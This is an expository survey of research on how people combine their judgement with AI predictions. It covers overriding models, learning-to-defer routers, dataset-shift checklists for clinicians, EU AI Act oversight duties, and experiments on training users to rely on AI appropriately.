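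Radiologists seem to make both mistakes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information that the AI lacked did. An earlier abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes the lack of improvement from AI to radiologists giving its predictions too little weight and ignoring their correlation with the radiologists' own information.

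### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of private information that justifies an override. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is certain, has a large effect, and is too rare for the formula to include.

Meehl nevertheless favoured formulas. In a 1996 paper, Grove and Meehl recall that by 1954 a formula had already equalled or beaten clinical judgement in about 20 studies. According to the website CogSci Summaries, Dawes, Faust and Meehl accept in a 1989 article that a clinician who spots a rare fact can beat the formula. But they warn that clinicians who are free to override it "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

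An invented example shows how quickly mistaken overrides can cancel the benefit of correct ones. A formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. Ten cases involve a real broken leg, and the formula gets all ten wrong. It gets 90% of the other 990 right, for a total of 891. A clinician who overrode the formula only in the ten broken-leg cases would get 901 right. But if she also saw exceptions in 90 ordinary cases and overrode those, she would turn 81 right answers into wrong ones and nine wrong answers into right ones. Her total would fall to 829, which is lower than if she had never overridden the formula.

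When both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding a yes-or-no prediction is worthwhile only if the prediction is more likely wrong than right. For a formula that is right 90% of the time, the odds of an error start at 1 to 9. A fact that only the clinician knows therefore justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as common among the formula's errors as among its correct predictions. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but an impression that the man is tired probably does not. The same calculation applies to bail judges who override a risk score.

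### Why experience may not teach this

People can fail to learn from experience which of their overrides are justified, and *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically why. In its model, a doctor decides for one patient after another whether to order a biopsy. She has her own opinion and a machine's recommendation, but does not know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She finds out whether a patient was ill only if she orders a biopsy, so only then can she update her belief about the machine.

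Suppose 20 in every 100 patients are ill. A better machine would recommend a biopsy for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a worse machine for 70% and 30%. A doctor has the better machine but doesn't know it, and at first she follows all its recommendations. Among 100 patients, she sees 18 correct alarms and eight false ones. The better machine is about 1.3 times as likely as the worse one to flag an ill patient, but the worse one is three times as likely to flag a healthy patient. The correct alarms therefore multiply the odds that her machine is better by about 92, while the false alarms divide them by 6,561. She loses confidence in the machine even though it is performing as a better machine should. The 72 healthy patients it correctly cleared never had a biopsy, so she doesn't see that it was right about them.

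Once her trust is low enough, she goes back to ordering biopsies on her own judgement. Some are for patients whom the machine would have cleared, and the results often show that the machine was right. Her trust then recovers and she follows the machine again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if illness is rarer than a certain threshold, which is about 33% for these figures under their formula.

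The doctor can also make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that a machine is better than she is when it is worse. This can happen if more than about 65% of patients are ill. Most of the machine's alarms are then correct simply because illness is common, and a doctor who follows it never finds out about the patients it missed.

These results depend on the doctor drawing no conclusions from patients she does not biopsy. The better machine would clear 74 of the first 100 patients and the worse one 62, so a doctor who knew how common the illness was could eventually tell the machines apart by counting the patients cleared. A hospital could also follow up a random sample of patients who had no biopsy. In a summary by ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, Gurkan calls for people to learn from machines constantly rather than selectively.

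People may learn little even from complete feedback if they stop checking the model's answers. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that a model's reliability affects what people retain only through the checks they make. People have little reason to check an assistant that is always right, so they may learn less from it about judging for themselves than from one they know to be fallible.

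### The no-free-lunch theorem

A hospital might prefer a fixed rule for combining the doctor's and the model's probabilities, such as averaging them or following whichever is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that no such rule is reliable, by which they mean never less accurate than the worst of the predictors, whatever the setting. They assume a yes-or-no question and two or more predictors, human or machine, whose probabilities are well calibrated. The rule turns those probabilities into an answer without using other information or randomness.

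According to the theorem, a reliable rule must always follow the same predictor. The only real exception is that it may depart from that predictor when another one gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

An invented hospital with 160 patients shows what goes wrong with averaging.

| Patients | True condition | Model's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
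| 15 | Healthy | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| 60 | Ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 5 | Ill | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 15 | Healthy | 25% | 80% | 52.5% |
| 60 | Ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | Ill | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |

The model and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the model outputs 80% for 75 patients, and 60 of them are ill. If any prediction above 50% counts as ill, the model and the doctor each get 20 patients wrong on their own. Averaging their predictions gets 30 wrong, and so does following the more confident of the two.

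The model's 80% is accurate for those 75 patients as a group, but the 15 of them to whom the doctor gives 25% are all healthy. Calibration describes each predictor separately, so it doesn't show how their errors are related. A hospital with records of both probabilities and the outcomes would see that 80% from one and 25% from the other always meant a healthy patient, and could get all 160 right.

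Errors also fall, from 20 to 15, if the hospital follows the model except when the doctor is certain. Peng and colleagues suggest this arrangement, in which one side decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. It is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee, because a doctor who is right in 95% of such cases may be right less often in the ones where the model disagrees.

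The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every possible setting, so it does not show that averaging usually fails. Combining opinions can work well when their errors are independent, or when someone has learned from data how the errors are related. The result also depends on scoring predictions by counting right and wrong answers. If the hospital instead scores the probabilities by their squared error, averaging is never worse than the worse predictor. In the table, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.098 to 0.068, even though it raises the number of wrong answers from 20 to 30.

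### Learning to defer

Learning to defer uses past records of this kind to let software decide who decides. A program called a router learns from cases for which the outcome and the person's answer are both on file, and then sends each new case either to the model or to the person. Let r(x) be 1 if the router sends a case with inputs x to the person and 0 if it leaves the case to the model. The router's objective is to minimise

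E[(1 − r(x)) × model's error + r(x) × person's error]

Each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over all the cases that might arrive. The best router sends a case to the person whenever, given x, the person is more likely than the model to be right. Developers can also add a penalty for using the person's time. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, include such a penalty and let the router choose what extra information to obtain for the expert, at a further penalty.

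Dividing cases between an AI and people can work better than asking a person to weigh the AI's advice on every case. Agarwal and Moehring (2025), studying fact-checking, found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

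Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a variant in which the person makes every decision and a program chooses only when to show advice. They asked 1,096 online participants to estimate the risk that defendants would break their release terms. The program, fitted to the answers of earlier participants, compared each person's first estimate with a risk model's and showed the model's only when it was likely to be closer to the truth. People scored 0.622 with this selective advice, 0.578 when they always saw the advice and 0.560 with none, where 1 is perfect. But people given selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break the terms, compared with 42% for those who always saw the advice. The test cases came from the same court dataset as the risk model's training data, so the experiment could not show how well selective advice works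 under distribution shift.

A router also lacks the person's private information. Suppose that, among patients with identical recorded data, a doctor is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, so the router leaves them all to the model. For one in five of these patients, however, the family has told the doctor something important, and she is right 98% of the time. If she took those patients and left the rest to the model, accuracy would be 83.6%. The router cannot pick them out because their inputs are the same as the other patients'. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best possible router can only average over the information that the person has and the software lacks. This supports letting the doctor take cases back, provided that she does not too often mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

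Distribution shift also affects learning to defer, because E is an average over one distribution of cases and the router estimates it from past cases. When the clothes shop begins collecting returns from the doorstep, the manager may become the better forecaster for one-size orders, but the router still assigns them to the model because they look the same as before. A router that relies on the model's confidence would also assign the measles patient to the classifier, because the classifier gives influenza such a high probability. The people can change too, as when new nurses replace the experienced ones whose answers the router learned from.

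Refitting the router requires both recent outcomes and recent answers from people. Once the router is in use, people stop answering the cases it sends to the model, so the hospital still has to give them some of those cases to find out whether they would now do better than the model.

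## What users are taught and what the law requires

Course descriptions, checklists and laws give some idea of how much anyone tries to teach users about what a model takes into account and what has changed since it was fitted. They cannot show whether the teaching improves decisions, because that requires comparing people who were taught with people who were not.

### Courses and exercises

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for 185 second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a patient's case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after getting access to the chatbot, and rated how much it had influenced their reasoning. The researchers scored the rankings against criteria fixed in advance.

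Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students who had done badly on the first ranking gained the most. Every student had the chatbot the second time, so some of the gain might have come from looking at the case again. Every student had also heard the lecture, so the scores do not isolate its effect.

Students whose accuracy changed, whether it rose or fell, rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Hayden's team concludes that students did not seem able to tell helpful influence from harmful influence, which would be consistent with automation bias. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student who gave up the right diagnosis under the chatbot's influence would be correct to call it influential, whether or not she thought the change was an improvement. A more telling result is that one student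 in seven did worse with the chatbot, despite the lecture on its limitations.

Hayden's team recommends following such practice with a discussion led by teaching staff. This could give students prompt feedback on whether they were right to change their minds, which doctors at work often lack.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* describes a lecture and workshop for second-year medical and dental students. Topics included using language models to study, summarise documents, find evidence and make clinical decisions. Pairs of students led four of the five workshop groups. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge and ability improved on every question, which was, in the paper's words, a success in "at least perceived learning". But students who feel more able to use a chatbot may still follow its wrong answers.

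Some courses are much longer. Doctors completed 20 hours of training before a randomised trial of faulty chatbot advice. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists course topics including what language models can do and how to word requests to them (prompt engineering).

Many future health workers do not feel prepared to use AI. In *AI Literacy and Training Needs Among French Midwifery Students*, a national survey of 190 students, 64% reported difficulty choosing an AI tool for a clinical problem and 66% reported difficulty explaining one to patients. Students interviewed at one site said they had little exposure to AI on their clinical placements. The students were judging their own ability, so these results do not show how many had taken a course.

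### A checklist of changes in the world

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, offers clinicians more specific guidance. It uses "dataset shift" to mean distribution shift that makes a model perform worse. Its checklist has 14 questions, each with an example, advice on recognising the problem and a remedy. Some of the advice is for clinicians and some is for the committee that oversees a hospital's AI.

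Three questions concern technology: new measuring devices, new ways of coding data and new software. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the data-management software changed, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Before such a switch, the committee should check that each of the model's inputs will come from the right field. Afterwards, it should watch the inputs and outputs for statistical changes. Clinicians should report any model that starts to behave differently for some group of patients. The remedy is to find the cause, then correct the inputs, refit the model or both.

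Another six questions, on population and setting, cover new patient groups, new kinds of clinic, new treatments, changes in how common a disease is, seasons, and unexpected events such as a new disease. One model that predicts rheumatoid arthritis outcomes scored 0.91 at a university hospital but 0.74 at a public hospital, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A committee can catch such a drop by first running a model without showing clinicians its output. Once the model is in use, clinicians should report predictions that seem less sensible in the new setting. Developers can then refit or adjust the model with local data.

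The last five questions concern behaviour: financial incentives, patients' habits, clinical practice, the naming of diseases, and the AI system's own effect on its users. For example, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately when the American agency that runs Medicare introduced new codes and payment categories. The recorded death rate among patients with sepsis fell at the same time, which suggests that hospitals had begun to record milder cases. Committees should ask administrators about such changes in advance, and clinicians should flag models that depend on diagnostic codes. The checklist recommends refitting or adjusting the model, and the supplement also suggests defining sepsis by clinical signs instead of billing records. Changing the definition seems better, because a model refitted to the new codes would partly predict what hospitals bill for.

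None of the 14 questions is about whether a score looks plausible. As in the clothes shop example, a score can look normal after conditions have changed. In medicine, a positive result on older troponin tests almost always meant a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests can be positive for other reasons. A model fitted on the old results would give a patient with a positive test the same score as before. A clinician who knows that the laboratory has changed its test has a reason to doubt the score before any outcomes are known.

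Finlayson and colleagues also advise clinicians to notice when predictions conflict with their own judgement. This sign is less reliable, because the clinician may be wrong. But the letter's advice is to report concerns, which is safer than overriding the model at every disagreement, since a mistaken override can harm a patient and a mistaken report only wastes some time. The committee can also look at many patients before it acts, as one did when it switched off a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan in April 2020. The checklist is therefore more useful for deciding whether a model still works than for deciding what to do about the next patient.

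The checklist is also harder to use if clinicians do not know a model's inputs. The supplement cites a finding that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. If a ward starts ordering a test for every patient, the model's risk scores may rise even though the patients are no sicker. Nurses who think the model uses only the results would see no reason to report the new routine. Finlayson's team recommends the checklist but reports no test of whether clinicians who use it notice more problems.

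### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and on deployers, which use the systems in their work. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) softened the Act's general duty on user training and postponed its rules on human oversight.

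| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025 (softer wording since 27 July 2026) |
| Article 14: make human oversight possible | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26: assign competent overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

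Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act applies even to a shop that uses AI to forecast sales. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, meaning that they had the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and were aware of its risks. The new wording requires only "measures to support the development of AI literacy", and organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must take into account what staff already know, the context in which they use the system and the people it affects. Legislators justified the change by arguing that strict duties did not suit every organisation and put an extra burden on smaller ones.

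The *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, explains that the law prescribes no course format or certificate. The regulator suggests teaching in three stages. Staff first learn the basics of data and AI, including general risks, perhaps through role play. They then study the systems their organisation uses and the specific risks and legal rules that apply. Finally, they receive training tailored to their roles. The regulator also recommends refresher courses, because systems and their uses change. It recommends written records too, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed. An employer could follow all of this advice without having staff practise on wrong predictions.

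More official guidance is due because the amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples and the AI Board, an EU advisory body, to adopt recommendations. Member states presented their work on AI literacy to the Board on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand their limitations, notice anomalies, interpret their output correctly and stop them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be free to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, a requirement that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight.

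The article warns against relying too much on a system but not against relying too little, although Berger's team found far more errors of underreliance than of overreliance. It also gives no standard for when an override is justified, so the clinician who overrode the formula for 90 false exceptions as well as ten real broken legs would be using the power to override as properly as one who overrode it only ten times.

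*Article 26*, as presented on the European Commission's page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. This is stricter than Article 4 because the overseers must actually be competent. But Article 26 does not specify what they must know or how an employer should test their knowledge.

Deployers who control a system's input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This requirement could help with covariate shift, for example if a hospital began to use a model on a new group of patients. It would help less in a case like Dina's, where a blood result never arrived, because a hospital's data can be representative overall and still contain a wrong value for one patient.

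Under Article 26, deployers must suspend a system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A hospital could use these logs to check whether its doctors were right to override the system, but the article does not require this check.

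As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Legislators postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

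Even then, the high-risk rules will not cover systems already in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older model outside these rules even after a new treatment made the model's predictions unreliable, as long as its design stayed the same.

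## Laboratory experiments on ways of training people

European law will require competent overseers but does not specify what they should learn. Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on this, because researchers decide who gets which lesson and know which predictions are wrong.

### Listing what a model takes into account

The demand planner ended up 35 units short on the Friday of the promotion because of naive advice weighting, the habit of giving a model the same weight whether or not one has private information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested for this habit in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In their first experiment, online participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. They tended towards naive weighting, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs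 the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, reduced error by 25%. A third experiment discouraged averaging and encouraged people to deviate from the algorithm only on the basis of private information, which reduced error by 34%.

A list of inputs plausibly helps because a planner can check whether it includes the promotion calendar before she adds her 60 units. This is also easy to teach. Checking is harder with a model like the Mayo Clinic's Control Tower, which has 126 inputs, or when the promotion affects a model's prediction indirectly through advance orders.

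A list of the model's inputs could even mislead Dina's nurse. She would find CRP on it and might reasonably assume that the risk score already reflected Dina's infection. But the list shows what the model is supposed to receive, and the model received something else on the night the laboratory feed failed.

### Feedback on accuracy

People also need to know roughly how their own accuracy compares with the model's. At the University of New South Wales in Sydney, 55 psychology students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and another 32 judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Both groups saw easy and hard images and had help from an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time. With the dots, a typical participant was right about 95% of the time on easy images and 52% on hard ones, barely better than guessing.

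With equal numbers of easy and hard images, someone who ignored the algorithm would get 73.5% right and someone who always followed it would get 70%. Someone who followed it on the hard images and ignored it on the easy ones would get 82.5%, and participants moved toward this strategy. Later experiments in the series added summary feedback, more practice and hints about strategy. These changes increased reliance on the algorithm, and participants also did more to test and verify its recommendations.

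They were more selective than most of the people in Berger's datasets, probably because they could see when a cloud of dots was hard to read. Dina's row of data has no such visible sign of difficulty.

Feedback can make people's judgements worse when no such pattern is visible. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people looked at report cards and judged which students had made the honours list. They had a simple rule, to answer yes for two or more A grades, which was right 70% of the time. Some also read a warning that people who try to beat the rule do worse. Most people still departed from the rule and scored lower than if they had always followed it. They departed from it more when they received feedback, perhaps because each failure of the rule looked like a reason to try something else.

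Feedback on a person's own record can reduce overconfidence. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues with 754 managers, who could make hiring decisions themselves or delegate them to an algorithm. The share who delegated rose from 34% to 50% when managers received feedback on their own hiring performance. More delegation is useful if the algorithm is better overall, but the feedback doesn't help managers identify the applicants the algorithm has misjudged.

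### Teaching people where a model fails

To judge predictions case by case, people have to know which kinds of case a model gets wrong. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) tried to teach this through carefully chosen examples, on the theory that people decide by comparing a new case with similar ones they remember. About half of the online workers who took the lessons identified where the AI went wrong, and their performance improved. Some of the difference between them and the other half, who took the same lessons, could be due to attentiveness, since people who concentrate are more likely both to find the pattern and to do well on the test.

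Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had software find the pattern and put it into words. In their main task, people said whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The researchers first had 25 people judge photographs alone and then with an AI's help. They then had the person's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer, and a record of when people chose to use the AI.

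Next, an image model turned each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs had similar numbers and lay close together. A search program looked for regions, meaning clusters of nearby photographs, where a simple rule such as "use the AI" or "ignore the AI" would most improve on people's existing habits. The gain from a rule in a region is

gain = errors under present habits − errors under the rule

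Suppose a region holds 100 photographs of highways at night, and people make 25 errors there under their present habits while the AI makes 10. The rule "use the AI" then has a gain of 15. After finding the region with the largest gain, the program counts that region's rule as learned and searches for the next region. It also applies penalties and limits so that each region is neither too small nor too large and one rule suits most of the photographs in it.

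A language model then wrote a first description of each region from the captions of 15 photographs inside it and five outside. The program searched for counterexamples, either photographs outside the region that fitted the description well or photographs inside that fitted it badly, and the model revised its description. In one case, the first description mentioned a highway at night in various kinds of weather. Comparison with a busy city street revealed that the highway was empty, which the captions had not mentioned.

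In each lesson, the learner judged one photograph from a region, saw the AI's answer and found out who was right. The screen then showed the region's description, the rule, more photographs, and how accurate people and the AI were in that region. Learners repeated any lesson they had got wrong. About 50 people in each group then judged 20 photographs. Mozannar's team ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5, now a very old language model.

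| Condition | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Rules on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Lessons and rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Simpler lessons, without descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Even the people without lessons had read a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph, such as 62% when there were one to four traffic lights and 90% when there were more than five. So the lessons seem to have helped people beyond what they learned from the card.

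It is less clear that the descriptions were what helped. The simpler lessons, which gave people practice and feedback on examples that another method had chosen, produced no significant gain. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment does not show that either was better.

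On the multiple-choice questions, the lessons made no difference. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people alone, which left few regions where people should ignore it. Its one-sentence explanations also often indicated that a question had no clear answer, so people already had a clue when to be careful. Showing the rules on screen without lessons lowered accuracy by about five points, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

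Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried showing people a model's weak spots case by case. They asked 272 people to judge whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year, with ten practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus. The AI was right in 80% of cases. The researchers fitted a second model, a decision tree, to sort the Californians into groups by how often the AI was right about them. One set of participants saw the AI's accuracy for similar people beside each prediction. The tree was a weak guide, telling right predictions from wrong ones only 66% of the time on data where guessing would achieve 50%.

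People without AI scored 78.0%. Those who saw only its predictions scored 79.0%, and those who also knew its overall accuracy scored 79.6%. People who saw the display of weak spots averaged 81.5%, and those who saw an ordinary confidence score averaged 82.5%. These last two groups did not differ significantly in how well they resisted the AI's errors, and both beat the AI by at most about one case in 40.

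Behzad's team chose the AI's eight errors so that four came with a low figure for confidence or accuracy and four with a misleadingly high one. People who saw either kind of figure rejected more of the errors with low figures, but accepted more of those with high figures, than people who saw only the predictions. Whether such displays help therefore depends on the mix of errors. If a distribution shift produced many confident errors, the displays could do more harm than good.

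### Practice with failures

Instructors can let people experience some of a tool's failures instead of describing them. Automation researchers use "complacency" to mean checking an automated system less than one should. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During practice, some experienced faults that set off no alarm, while others heard only that failures might occur.

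People who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were as complacent as the others about the system's diagnoses and as prone to commission errors. They had learned to watch for faults when the alarm was silent, but not to question a diagnosis. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on commission errors.

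In a 2008 experiment on a process-control simulation, trainees experienced rare failures of a decision aid that recommended diagnoses. They checked its recommendations more carefully afterwards, but some complacency remained. The two experiments suggest that people learn to guard against the particular failure they have experienced. For example, a nurse who has practised with a server outage may still trust a blood result filed under the wrong name.

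Seeing a machine fail seems to affect people. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether the failure was its first or second. Failures had stronger effects than good experiences did.

Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but did not change the rate of commission errors. A well-known review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The missed-alarm results support this conclusion as a warning that some errors will remain, but it is too pessimistic if it means that training users has no effect.

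### Learning to judge one's own certainty

To decide whether to override a prediction, people also need to judge how likely they are to be right themselves. They tend to be too certain, and this is hard to correct. Earlier courses often combined expert instruction with personal feedback, and it can take 100 or more judgements just to measure how miscalibrated someone is. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people could learn better habits by watching an AI's probabilities.

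In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and having too many of them points to cancer. The novices began with 100 cells and saw the right answer after each. Then they practised with a 94% accurate image classifier, seeing its output after each of their own judgements. Finally, they judged more cells without feedback or AI, for a bonus that depended on how good their probability estimates were.

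Three groups practised with the same classifier but saw different outputs. The first saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because the researchers had fitted it to human judgements. The second saw probabilities corrected to match the classifier's accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "not blast".

Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, an average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The fitted curves imply that when a typical member of this group gave a 90% chance of a blast, the true chance was about two-thirds before practice with the AI and about three-quarters in the final test. The other groups' calibration error hardly changed.

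The corrected display was accurate about the classifier but a bad example for the learner, because a novice who is right about 70% of the time should not be as certain as a classifier that is right 94% of the time. All three groups became about three percentage points more accurate, with no clear differences between them. This suggests that people in the cautious group mostly learned to moderate all their estimates and learned little about which cells were difficult. Participants also worked alone, so the experiment does not show whether they would have become better at deciding when to follow an AI.

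A display that teaches well may be a poor choice while people are using the AI. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found signs that people make better decisions when an AI displays more confidence than it should. The exaggeration may compensate for people's habit of giving advice too little weight. Mozannar and colleagues object that the method deliberately misleads people about the model's ability. Exaggerated confidence would also be risky after a distribution shift, because it would push people towards the model's errors just as these became more common.

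### Tests on unfamiliar cases

Few experiments have looked at how people use predictions after a distribution shift. An early one, Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), studied covariate shift. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), it found that people relied on the model more for cases unlike its training data, where the model was less accurate. This may be because people also find unfamiliar cases harder and look for help. The Sydney students also relied more on the algorithm for hard images, but for them this was the right strategy, because the algorithm was equally accurate on easy and hard images.

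The same paper describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people predicted rearrests or a person's profession with an AI's help. Results differed clearly between familiar and unfamiliar cases. The researchers suggested that a person and an AI together are more likely to beat either one alone on unfamiliar cases, because the AI is less accurate on them. The pair can therefore beat the AI on unfamiliar cases and still do worse than they did on familiar ones.

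*Warnings and Endorsements* extends the idea of naive weighting to unfamiliar cases. It proposes that people vary their adjustments to an AI's predictions too little between cases that resemble the training data and cases that don't. For example, a planner might change every forecast by about five units, even though ordinary weeks need almost no change and a heatwave needs a change of 50.

These experiments examined how people behave and do not show whether teaching would help. The lessons on traffic lights do not show this either, because the test photographs came from the same collection as those in the lessons. If the city replaced its cameras, a rule such as "use the AI on empty highways at night" could become wrong, and a driver who had learned it well might be worse off than one who had never heard it.

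### When people stop answering "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response to a doubtful prediction is to leave the question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

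In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without a bonus, average confidence was 30 for people working alone and 76 for people with access to the AI, even though those with access got far fewer answers right.

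Marcoccia's team then tested whether money would help. Some participants earned a bonus of ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering makes money on average only if the person is more than 50% likely to be right. The table gives the results for 843 people. Those in a bonus group saw a reminder of the rule with every question.

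| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no bonus | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no bonus | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, bonus | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, bonus | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Incentives made people with AI more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3, and got more answers right. But they declined to answer far less often than people without AI. These figures imply that they lost about six cents per question, while people without AI lost about half a cent and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. In a further experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people with AI declined 1% of the questions when there was no bonus and 7% when there was one.

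Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But it may have been more sensible from the participants' side, since nobody had warned them that the questions were traps, and a chatbot might well know about films. Three newer models the researchers checked often answered all but the hardest question correctly. So the experiments show how easily people accept plausible answers, but not how often they would stop declining if the AI were usually right. The researchers list that as an open question, along with whether teaching people how language models fail would help.

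Incentives can also increase reliance. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, described in the introduction to the special issue, people estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm's advice and put in more effort when they were paid for performance. The results of both experiments would make sense if money encourages people to think harder about whether advice is good, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

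### Dividing the cases instead

An employer could also avoid the problem by letting software decide the cases it handles best, as in the fact-checking research. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) explains how to choose which cases to automate.

Let x be the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement is true, and assume that these estimates are well calibrated. Software that picks the likelier answer is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of cases with estimate x that people get right when they see the estimate. The employer should automate a case whenever the software's probability of being right is higher than V(x). For example, if people are right 88% of the time when they see an estimate of 95%, the software should decide. If they are right 70% of the time when they see 55%, a person should decide.

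The researchers measured V(x) in one online experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, and tested all five in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The method requires no theory of why people misuse advice, because V(x) already includes the effect of their mistakes.

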